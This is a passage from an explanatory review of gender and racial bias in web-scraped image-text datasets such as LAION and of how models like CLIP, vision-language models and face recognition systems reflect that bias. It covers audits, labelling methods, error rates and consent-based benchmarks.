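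The rates also depend on what one classifier scores as hateful. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hateful and others merely partisan. Girrbach and colleagues later ran the same classifier on their full copy of LAION-400M and got similar results, so the sampling was sound. But they found that many of the captions with high hatefulness scores were NSFW. Captions of images showing women scored higher than those of men on all three measures, which is consistent with the classifier's training to detect misogyny.

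The 2023 audit also tested whether filtering images would remove the hateful captions. LAION-2B-en has an NSFW score for each image, based on the image alone, and LAION recommends dropping images that score 0.5 or more. About 6% of those images had hateful captions, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But the filter removes few images overall, so the audit's figures imply that roughly two thirds of the hateful captions would remain.

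### Labelling every person in LAION-400M

The caption counts in these two audits could not show who was in the pictures. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues published labels for nearly every visible person in LAION-400M.

The researchers first ran an object detector, YOLO11, which drew 276.8 million boxes around people. LAION's images are only 256 pixels wide, and many of the boxes were tiny. The researchers discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer matched human ones reliably. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images. One person checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't human, and 7.5% included someone the detector had missed.

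The researchers labeled the boxes by gender with a small classifier, which they trained on labels from three larger models that can answer questions about images (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6). Running all three on 200 million boxes would have taken a lot of compute. Instead, each model sorted the same 3 million boxes into "male", "female", "mixed" (people of both genders in one box) and "unclear". The researchers then picked 25,000 boxes per label on which all three models agreed, but relaxed this rule for "mixed", partly because LLaVA rarely assigned that label. They trained a CLIP-type model on these 100,000 boxes and used it to label the rest.

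For race, a random sample would have contained few people from the smaller groups, so the researchers searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms and drew a million boxes for each of seven categories. A box qualified as training data only if all three models chose the category that matched its search term, such as South Asian for a box found through the word "India". Of the candidates for the Black category, 33.5% qualified, compared with only 2.7% of those for Latino. The final training data had 25,000 boxes per category and another 25,000 labelled "unclear".

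Requiring all three models to agree filters out labels peculiar to one model, but it also means the classifier was trained on the people who looked most typical by all three models' standards. A person from Peru would be left out of the training data if one model labeled them Latino and another labeled them White. The classifier may miss many such people, so its count of Latino people could well be too low.

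About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Only 17% of the images include both men and women. When an image shows only one gender, every word of its caption is associated with that gender.

White people are the largest racial group, at about 28% of boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the second-largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race, and more than half of the rest are White. The true share of White people may be higher, since in tests the classifier labelled them "unclear" more often than others. But the researchers saw signs of a similar problem with Black people, so it is hard to say how much the proportions would change.

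The researchers applied the same method to CC12M, another web-scraped dataset, and found a similar mix with a somewhat larger White share, so the imbalance is not limited to LAION.

China is the most common country name in LAION-400M's captions, appearing with 1.78 million images. Fewer than a quarter of those images show a person, and some presumably show porcelain. The United States has the most images with people, at 603,457, just ahead of India with 601,939. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear less often than their populations would suggest.

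### Who appears with crime words and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at the company these groups keep. They listed 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "terrorist", "fraud" and "arrest", found the images whose captions contained them, and set aside images where gender or race was mixed or unclear. For each group, they calculated the relative change in its share of images:

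$$\Delta = \frac{\text{group's share of images with crime words}}{\text{group's share of the dataset}} - 1$$

A value of 1 means that the group's share doubles, and −0.5 means that it halves. For men, the change was +57%. The box counts give a rough idea of what that means. Men make up 42 of every 77 boxes with a clear gender, or 54.5%, so they would have to make up about 85.6% of the people in images with crime words:

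$$\Delta = \frac{85.6}{54.5} - 1 \approx 0.57$$

The actual share is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers counted images rather than boxes, and the gap between men and women is smaller in images.

| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
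| White | −22% |

Each percentage is a change relative to that group's share of the whole dataset. The Middle Eastern share triples, but from a very low level. The whole dataset has about four White people for every Black person, and applying the changes gives about two for every one in images with crime words. White people remain the largest group in those images, but by a much smaller margin.

The captions also don't necessarily describe anyone as a criminal. A picture captioned with the word "arrest" might show a police officer, a lawyer or the victim, and some of the 63 words, such as "battery" and "conviction", have innocent meanings. But the figures do show that someone who looks Middle Eastern is much more likely than average to appear next to such words. CLIP learns from whole captions, so it can pick up the association regardless of who committed the crime.

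Captions about men and Middle Eastern people were also more negative in general. The researchers scored the captions with VADER, which rates text using a list of positive and negative words, and ignored neutral captions. Of the captions about men, 33% were negative, compared with 21% for women. Captions about people labelled Middle Eastern had the highest rate, at 40%. The difference between men and women also appeared when the researchers used a trained sentiment classifier.

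Men appear more often with crime and negative language, while captions of women are more often hateful or sexual, so a single "bias score" for gender would hide these differences.

The researchers also looked for topics without choosing the words in advance. They had a model write a description of each person, grouped the descriptions into recurring themes, and calculated which themes appeared with each group more often than chance would predict. Weapons and the military were associated with Middle Eastern men, basketball with Black men, ageing and ice hockey with White men, and beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers with White women.

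The analysis of the descriptions is the least reliable part of the study, because a model generated them and may have added stereotypes. Crime-related words appeared about twice as often in descriptions of people labelled Middle Eastern as in those of people labelled White, but they were rare for both groups, appearing in at most 0.3% of descriptions. Some of the themes make little sense, such as the link between Black women and volcanic eruptions.

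### How far to trust machine-made labels

All the findings about race depend on a classifier that guesses it from a small picture. In the human check of 648 images, kappa for race was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 between them and the classifier. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

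There are eight possible labels (seven races and "unclear"). If all were equally common, two people guessing at random would agree on one image in eight, so $p_e$ would be 0.125. A kappa of 0.654 would then mean that they agreed on about 70% of the images:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.697 - 0.125}{1 - 0.125} \approx 0.654$$

Two people labeling the same picture would therefore disagree about three times in ten. They mostly disagreed about whether someone was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and whether someone was East or Southeast Asian. The classifier agrees with a person almost as often as a second person would, but that is a low standard when people disagree this much. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the labels right, because people can share stereotypes and nobody asked the people in the pictures about their race.

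The 648 images may also have been easier to label than most. Girrbach and colleagues chose them to cover each of the classifier's labels, and say that this made agreement higher than in other studies. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had three workers label each person in a sample of web images and got a kappa of only 0.41 for ethnicity. Agreement on skin colour was lower, at 0.24 on a six-step scale, but rose to 0.59 when they merged the steps into lighter and darker. For gender, kappa was 0.89.

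With this much disagreement, a race label is unreliable for any one person. Labels for small groups are even less reliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 600 look White and 30 look Middle Eastern. The classifier correctly labels 28 of the 30, but also labels 18 of the White people (3%) as Middle Eastern. Of the 46 people with that label, 39% are White. The classifier's official precision for this category is 92%, but that comes from a test set with equal numbers from each group, unlike the dataset.

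Comparisons between groups can still hold despite many such mistakes. Random mistakes make the groups look more alike, so the real differences would be larger than the measured ones. Mistakes that depend on the content of the picture are a bigger problem. If the race classifier treats military gear as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, much as the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing, part of the 206% increase comes from the labelling. Having people label race in a sample of the images paired with crime words would be a good way to check.

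The gender results are more reliable, because the gender classifier matched the labels from Garcia's workers in 95% of cases. So the finding that men appear more often with crime words is unlikely to be a labelling error.

### Counts from other datasets

Garcia and colleagues used images from Google Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million web images with cleaned-up alt-text. Its makers had removed pornography and replaced names with general terms, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor". Workers labelled 35,347 people in 18,889 of the images. When they judged gender and race, they saw only the person, cut out of the picture, so that the surroundings wouldn't influence them.

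They labelled 63.6% of the people as men and 35.1% as women. White people made up 62.5%, and no other racial group exceeded 10%. The sample had 13,651 White men and 823 Black women. The men were more often playing sports (26.9%, compared with 5.1% of the women), while 42.8% of the women were posing, twice the rate for men.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that the web-scraped Conceptual Captions is less balanced than the hand-captioned COCO, because the gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points in Conceptual Captions and 23.7 in COCO. But many more people in COCO had no clear gender label, which shrinks its gap. Among people with clear labels, Conceptual Captions is slightly more balanced, if anything. Men make up 64% of those labelled for gender in Conceptual Captions and 67% in COCO, while people with darker skin make up 16% of those labelled for skin colour in Conceptual Captions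 and 12% in COCO.

The most recent count of faces in LAION-5B used the version that LAION re-released in 2024 after withdrawing the original. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found 79,902 usable faces in the images they managed to download, and ran two face classifiers on them, FairFace and DeepFace. FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the dataset, and DeepFace labelled more than 70% male. The margin of error from sampling was about half a percentage point, but the choice of classifier changed the result by around ten points, and no human labels are available to check which classifier is more accurate.

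The classifiers agreed on several patterns. White people made up 50% to 60% of faces. Women were over-represented among younger adults and men among older ones, with the shift at age 30 in FairFace's results and 40 in DeepFace's. The multilingual part of the dataset was only slightly more racially diverse than the English part, and even more male.

| Audit | Who or what labelled the people | Men, among those with a clear gender | White, among those with a clear race |
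|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, Conceptual Captions | Three workers per person | 64% | About 63% |
| Girrbach and colleagues, LAION-400M | Classifiers trained on three models' agreed labels | About 55% | More than half |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, LAION-5B | FairFace and DeepFace | 57–61% or over 70% | 50–60% |

Some dataset creators now audit their own datasets before release. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators. Nearly half the images come from LAION, and about 13% are computer-generated. The team used a single model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to label about 5 million of them. They required it to describe the visual evidence before choosing a label and to answer "unknown" if there wasn't enough evidence.

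In MONET, European and North American settings dominated, as in the older datasets, but gender was roughly balanced. Most people had medium skin tones, and both lighter and darker tones were under-represented, whereas in Conceptual Captions nearly half of the people had the second-lightest of six tones. MONET's makers kept only large, attractive images and added artificial ones, which may have changed who appears. But they also recorded the predominant gender of each image instead of counting individuals, and no person checked the model's labels. Until someone does, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement comes from the images and how much from the way they were measured.

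## What tests of trained models show

Researchers can also test a trained model even when its maker keeps the training data secret. They compare its error rates for different groups, give it a list of labels to choose from, or ask it questions about pictures that differ only in the person's gender or race.

### Error rates in face analysis and recognition

The best-known comparison of error rates is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. They used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, the set of portraits that Dulhanty and Wong later used to check their own gender model. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but stayed below 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024). An average for all women, or for all darker-skinned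 people, would have understated the highest error rates. These figures are now out of date, since the companies' systems had improved by the time of a retest.

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, computes a similarity score for the two lists, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false negative occurs when two photographs of the same person fall below it. Most systems use the same threshold for everyone, so if an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, that group gets more false positives.

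The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit, and reported in 2019 that most of them performed differently across demographic groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, false negatives depend strongly on photo quality, so underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people can raise them. False positives vary between groups even in good photographs. One possible cause is that the training data includes too few people from some groups, but NIST can't confirm this for a particular algorithm because it tests algorithms as black boxes.

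The gaps can still be large. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's work, Grother (2026) reported one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched photographs of two different men born in Poland once in 24,000 comparisons. For men born in Ghana, it did so once in 1,550, about 15 times as often.

Searching a whole database gives the software many more chances to find a wrong match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test that searches for 858,098 photographs in a database of 727,975 others, using country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. In one example, the false-positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another, the rate was never more than three times that of Eastern European women.

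Part of the difference comes from the makeup of the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. People are most likely to be falsely matched to strangers from their own group. If false positives rise in proportion to the number of those strangers, the gaps per woman in the database are about 60 times for East Asian women (200 × 27,994 ÷ 94,115) and 50 times for West African women (19 × 27,994 ÷ 10,675). This correction is rough because some algorithms don't follow that pattern. NIST warns that its figures don't carry over to other databases, but they can be used to compare algorithms, and the best algorithms have much smaller gaps than the worst.

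Overall accuracy has improved greatly. Grother expects a search with a leading algorithm to succeed if the photographs are good and the database has a recent enough one of the person, though he lists demographics among the remaining caveats. Software that estimates age from a face is also improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

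Laboratory tests don't measure what people do with a match. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition errors by March 2026. One woman, eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect wasn't pregnant. A better algorithm might have avoided the false match, but a careful look at the footage would also have prevented the arrest.

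### Giving CLIP a list of labels

No face can be correctly labeled "criminal", so researchers testing CLIP measure how often the model assigns such labels to each group instead of counting errors in the usual way.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested how OpenAI's CLIP model classified 10,000 images from FairFace, a racially balanced face dataset. The possible labels were 14 ordinary ones, one for men and one for women of each of seven races, plus three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

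| Group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The model gave non-human labels to Black people far more often than to any other group, but it gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian people. The other labels on the list may explain this. If web captions rarely call anyone white, as COCO's captions rarely did, "white man" may be a poor match for a White face, which makes "criminal" more likely to rank first. The model also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

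Adding the label "child" to the list, without changing the model, halved the share of 10-to-19-year-olds given a crime-related or non-human label, from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their thirties, the share barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

Looking only at the top label can also hide associations. Agarwal and colleagues used CLIP to assign occupations to pictures of members of the US Congress, first counting every occupation with a probability of at least 4%. The most likely labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the cut-off to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

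*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* used a similar list to test whether more training data makes a model less biased. Birhane and colleagues took 14 CLIP-type models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en, and gave them the same seven harmful labels plus "human being". The test pictures were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. Three model designs had versions trained on each dataset. The table gives the share of men each design labelled "criminal", first with the smaller dataset and then with the larger one.

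| Model design | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (151 million parameters) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-B/16 (150 million) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-L/14 (428 million) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

When trained on more data, the two smaller models used "criminal" less often and the larger one used it far more often. The paper reports the larger model's increases as 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but these are percentage points, and the share for Black men rose more than sixfold.

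Most of that increase was a shift from a second crime-related label. In the paper's breakdown by label, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" hardly changed. The larger model had already labelled most of these men "suspicious person" when trained on less data. If the two labels are combined, results worsened most for White women, whose "human being" rate fell by 56 points, followed by Latina women, whose rate fell by 41. The paper's headline finding about Black and Latino men therefore depends on treating "criminal" as worse than "suspicious person", which is reasonable but partly a judgement about the words.

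Rates for the non-human labels were close to zero in every model, unlike in OpenAI's earlier test. The high rates for "criminal" may partly reflect the pictures, because a photo of an expressionless person facing the camera against a plain background looks like a mugshot.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels, or a different wording for "human being", could reverse the results. They also couldn't control training details such as batch size and the number of passes through the data. The experiment shows that more data doesn't reliably reduce this bias, but it included only one larger design, so it can't establish that large models in general get worse. There is some other evidence for concern. Girrbach and colleagues cite a comparison in which moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B doubled the gender skew of open CLIP-type models and significantly increased their race skew.

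The test can also be reversed, so that models rank pictures by how well they match a label. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used four CLIP-type models to find the 100 FairFace pictures closest to each of 33 healthcare jobs. Men made up 88% to 95% of the pictures for "ambulance driver" and only 1% to 10% for "nurse". But for "dermatologist", two models returned about 80% men and the other two 24% and 13%. Neither a general stereotype about doctors nor the results of a single model would have predicted this disagreement. The method exaggerates small preferences, because a slight difference in average similarity can decide who fills the first 100 places in a large collection.

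### Asking vision-language models about people

A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about pictures. Researchers usually test it for bias by showing it matched pictures, such as a man and a woman in the same setting, and asking a question like "Is this person a CEO or a secretary?" If the answers vary with gender, the model is biased. Many recent models refuse to answer.

For *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of four such tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused or gave unusable answers to 49% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for 81% to 100%. Some open models also refused most of the prompts. Refusing to guess a stranger's job from a photograph is sensible, but it leaves too few answers to show whether the model would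 treat people differently in other situations.

The researchers therefore switched from questions about the person in the picture to unrelated tasks, such as writing a story about an imaginary person, explaining a college-level term or answering exam questions. With each task, they attached a FairFace portrait and a note such as "I've attached my photo", as if the portrait showed the user. None of the models they checked refused. Another model extracted each character's job and other traits from the stories, with no information about which portrait had accompanied each story.

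All 20 models in the study gave different answers to different groups. Stories for male users more often had mechanics as characters, and stories for female users more often had nurses. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race in the story task. The 16 open models scored 21 to 48 for gender and 22 to 28 for race. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give White users harder explanations of physics terms than it gave other groups.

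Some of the difference in stories may come from stereotypes about the character rather than the user. A model might make the character a woman because the user is one, and then give her a stereotypically female job. Hirota and colleagues accept the first step as personalisation. The second is still a stereotype, but it differs from choosing a story about nurses because the user is female. Chance pushes even a fair model's scores above zero, so GPT-5's score of 0.5 for gender on exam questions is little evidence of bias.

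A model's score on one task barely predicted its scores on the others, with correlations between tasks ranging from −0.11 to 0.21. Bigger models were not consistently fairer, and Gemma 3, which Google says received safety training, often did worse than models without such training. Hirota and colleagues suggest that companies reduce bias by monitoring and updating their models after release, but they didn't test this. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and their makers have released several successors since.

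Models can also avoid mentioning gender without being neutral about it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four small open models on more than 800 AI-generated images of workers in 15 occupations, with the face hidden or turned away. A person discarded any image with a visible sign of gender. When asked to describe what the worker was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender.

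When asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", all four models called firefighters male every time. They also called 88% to 97% of hairdressers male, although women hold 92% of hairdressing jobs in the United States. Makeup artists were the only group the models consistently called female. A model that only repeated stereotypes about jobs would have called the hairdressers female, so these models seem to treat male as the default.

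To check whether the models' answers matched their internal representations, the researchers converted the numbers that represent each small patch of a picture into the space the model uses for words. They then found the 20 nearest words from a list balanced between male and female terms. A patch's score is the number of female words minus the number of male words, divided by 20, so a patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores 0.4. Pictures of babysitters often leaned female by this measure even when the model answered "male". The female association was strongest in the middle of the network and weakened towards the output, while the male association kept growing.

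This internal measure is less certain than the answers. Its results correlated at only 0.52 with those of a separate classifier that Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained to detect gender. All the pictures came from one image generator, so they may also contain cues that a human checker would miss. Changing the workers' clothes from blue to pink substantially reduced the male association.

The direction of the bias can change with the task. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, measured bias in six open models as the error rate for men minus the error rate for women. In one task, the models were given a picture of a person at work and had to choose "his" or "her" in a phrase like "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". MiniCPM-o 2.6 made errors 27.5 percentage points more often for women, while Phi-3.5-vision made them 13 points more often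 for men. When the same two models wrote captions for COCO pictures, the gap was 0.09 points for each.

The near-zero gaps for captions are partly due to the scoring, which counts a caption with no gendered word as correct, so a model that always writes "person" gets a perfect score. A model can't avoid errors this way in the pronoun task, but that task had only 138 pictures, so each mistake moves a group's error rate by about 1.4 points.

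Example pictures in the prompt can reverse a model's bias. When the prompt included eight captioned examples that all showed women, MiniCPM-o's gender gap went from 27.5 points against women to 27.2 points against men. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia found that examples showing only one gender mainly increased errors for the other. Common measures of caption quality didn't reflect the change.

### Benchmarks built with consent

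Agarwal, Hirota and Siddiqui all tested models on FairFace, which consists mostly of photographs from the web with race and gender labels that annotators guessed. The people photographed never agreed to appear in such tests. Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI compared 27 datasets that researchers had used to test fairness and found that only four mentioned consent.

The Chicago Face Database paid its participants $20 each and let them choose their own race and gender from a short list. Dollar Street obtained consent but did not state AI development as a purpose. The two versions of Casual Conversations include more people, 3,011 and 5,567, but mostly show them indoors from the shoulders up, so the datasets are unsuitable for testing software that detects whole bodies or estimates their pose.

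Sony published its own dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in *Nature* in November 2025. Three data vendors recruited participants online, and each participant submitted up to ten pictures of themselves and described their pronouns, ancestry, hair and surroundings. Other workers outlined faces, clothes and body parts. Software painted over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and people then checked every picture. The median participant received 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money.

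The vendors delivered 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and the team kept 10,318. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000. The total comes to about $74 per image kept, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project over two to three years. Even at $10.75 an image, a dataset as large as LAION-400M would cost more than $4 billion.

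Payment also attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 images that might not have shown the person who submitted them. They then searched the web for 400 randomly chosen people from those who remained, found pictures of 14 (3.5%), and removed those too. The vendors had paid more to people from groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which may have encouraged some participants to submit pictures of strangers. In those cases, the self-reported age and ancestry would also have been false.

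Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, including detecting people, detecting faces and checking whether two pictures show the same face. Models most often did best on younger people, those with lighter skin and those with Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, those with darker skin and those with African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on a group of men with African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did worst on a group of men with European ancestry.

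The detailed labels sometimes showed why a model failed. RetinaFace performed worse on men partly because more of them were bald. Face-matching models were less accurate for women, which the researchers attributed to women's more varied hairstyles. A developer could fix that gap by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting more pictures of women.

Results from different test sets can conflict. Person detectors were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but for lighter-skinned people on FACET. The main difference between the datasets seems to be how much of the body is visible. When the researchers looked only at FHIBE pictures showing most of the body, one detector's accuracy no longer differed significantly by skin tone. This doesn't prove that skin tone has no effect, because the smaller sample makes a real difference harder to detect.

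FHIBE has limits as a test. Nearly 45% of its images come from Africa and only 4.4% from Europe. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer. Its subjects usually stand close to the camera and near the centre of the picture. This probably helps explain why, on many tasks, models did better on it than on web-scraped test sets.

The researchers also tested two general-purpose models, CLIP, from OpenAI, and BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she", another sign that models treat men as the default. It often got the gender wrong for men with long hair, and it linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes.

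BLIP-2 misidentified the gender of people who use "she" about five times as often as it did for people who use "he". When it was asked what someone's job was, its answers sometimes included "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief", and they differed by the person's pronouns and ancestry. When it was asked what crime a person had committed, which no picture in the dataset could show, it gave toxic answers more often for men, people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry.

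## How dataset contents predict model behaviour

A test of a finished model can show that it treats men and women differently, but not why. The training data can cause this in several ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### From labels and captions to behaviour

The simplest link between data and behaviour is the list of labels, because a supervised classifier can output only those labels. ImageNet Roulette labelled visitors' photos with slurs because ImageNet-21K had slurs among its categories. Deleting a category therefore prevents classifiers trained afterwards from outputting that label, but it doesn't affect other labels or existing classifiers. It also doesn't help with CLIP-type models, whose users write their own labels.

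Models also tend to do worse on groups with few examples. Training reduces the average error, and a group that makes up 1% of the images can add at most one percentage point to the error rate. Training therefore favours visual cues that improve accuracy on the other 99%, even if they cause errors on that group.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The models had to decide whether each person had blond hair, and they typically did worst on blond men, the rarest group in the dataset. Models trained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group where a model does worst. The rank correlation was 0.57 (1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated). The correlation with model size was weaker,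 at 0.48. When only model size changed, larger models had lower worst-group accuracy in 16 of 26 comparisons.

These results are consistent with scarcity causing errors, but they don't separate it from other possible causes. The models were not trained on CelebA, and the study did not count the blond men in their training data. Web captions probably also use "blonde" mostly for women, so a model could miss blond men because of that association, however many it had seen.

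Models learn associations of this kind in training because they improve predictions, even when every caption is accurate. Suppose a CLIP-type model has to match photographs with the captions "nurse" and "surgeon". In this invented dataset, there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, all in blue scrubs, and 90% of the nurses and 30% of the surgeons are women. The scrubs don't distinguish the two jobs, so a model that ignores gender is right half the time. A model that picks "nurse" for every woman and "surgeon" for every man is right 80% of the time, because it correctly labels 90% of the nurses and 70% of the surgeons.

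Captions spread such associations further than category labels do, because CLIP matches a whole caption to a whole picture, so each word becomes associated with everyone in it.

Removing the direct signs of gender from pictures doesn't necessarily remove the association, because other features can act as proxies. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) hid different parts of COCO's pictures and trained a classifier on each version to guess the perceived gender of the people in them.

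| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, without the background | 92.7% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The same points, with size and location equalised | 58.0% |
| The picture's average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

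An AUC of 58% means that, given one picture of a man and one of a woman, the classifier would rank them correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That is a weak signal, but it comes from only three numbers that don't describe the person. Meister and colleagues suggest that many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. The rectangle in the fourth row also reveals some information about the person, since its size and position show how large they were in the picture and where they stood.

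The researchers also examined a debiasing method that trains a model to obscure image features linked to gender, and found that 76.8% of the information it removed came from the scene rather than the person. Such a method may therefore remove information that a model needs to recognise objects. A classifier trained to guess gender will use weak cues that another model might ignore, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models rely on all these cues.

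### Associations learned without labels

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested whether models can learn bias from images alone, without offensive or stereotyped labels. They used two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, that had been trained on the images of ImageNet-1K without their labels. iGPT learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it, while SimCLRv2 learned to recognise when two images were cropped, recoloured or blurred versions of the same original.

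The test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts such as "male" and "career". Steed and Caliskan replaced reaction times with the similarity between the lists of numbers that a model produces for different pictures. To test the link between gender and careers, they used pictures of men ($X$), women ($Y$), careers ($A$) and families ($B$). For each picture $w$ of a person, they took its average similarity to the career pictures, $\overline{\cos}(w, A)$, and subtracted its average similarity to the family ones:

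$$s(w) = \overline{\cos}(w, A) - \overline{\cos}(w, B)$$

They then subtracted the average result for women, $\bar{s}_Y$, from the average for men, $\bar{s}_X$, and divided by the standard deviation across all the pictures of people, $\sigma$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

If pictures of men are on average 0.06 closer to careers than to families, pictures of women are 0.02 closer, and the standard deviation is 0.05, the effect size $d$ is 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large. To test whether a result could be due to chance, Steed and Caliskan reassigned the pictures to the two groups in every possible way and counted how often the difference was larger than the real one.

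They ran 15 tests based on ones that psychologists had used with people. In eight, at least one model showed a significant association in the same direction as people do. The table shows seven of the 15 tests. An asterisk marks a difference so large that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time.

| Association tested | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant things, insects with unpleasant ones | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
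| Men with careers, women with family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| Arab-Muslims with unpleasant things, others with pleasant ones | 10 | 0.86* | 1.06* |
| Lighter skin with pleasant things, darker skin with unpleasant ones | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| European Americans with pleasant things, African Americans with unpleasant ones | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |

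Across the 15 tests and both models, 10 of the 30 results pass the 5% threshold, compared with the one or two expected by chance. So the models had learned some human-like associations, but any single result is less certain. Only the career and Arab-Muslim associations pass the threshold in both models.

The results on race depend heavily on which pictures are used. With the six pictures per group from the original psychological test, both models associated African Americans slightly more with pleasant things, but not significantly. With 40 pictures per group from web searches, iGPT strongly associated White people with pleasant things and Black people with unpleasant ones (1.16).

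Steed and Caliskan also had iGPT complete portraits of ten artificial people, cropped below the neck. It generated eight completions of each portrait. In 52.5% of the completions for women, the model added a bikini or a low-cut top. For men, 42.5% of completions showed a suit or other work clothes, and 7.5% showed the man shirtless or in a low-cut top. The gap is large, although ten faces are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

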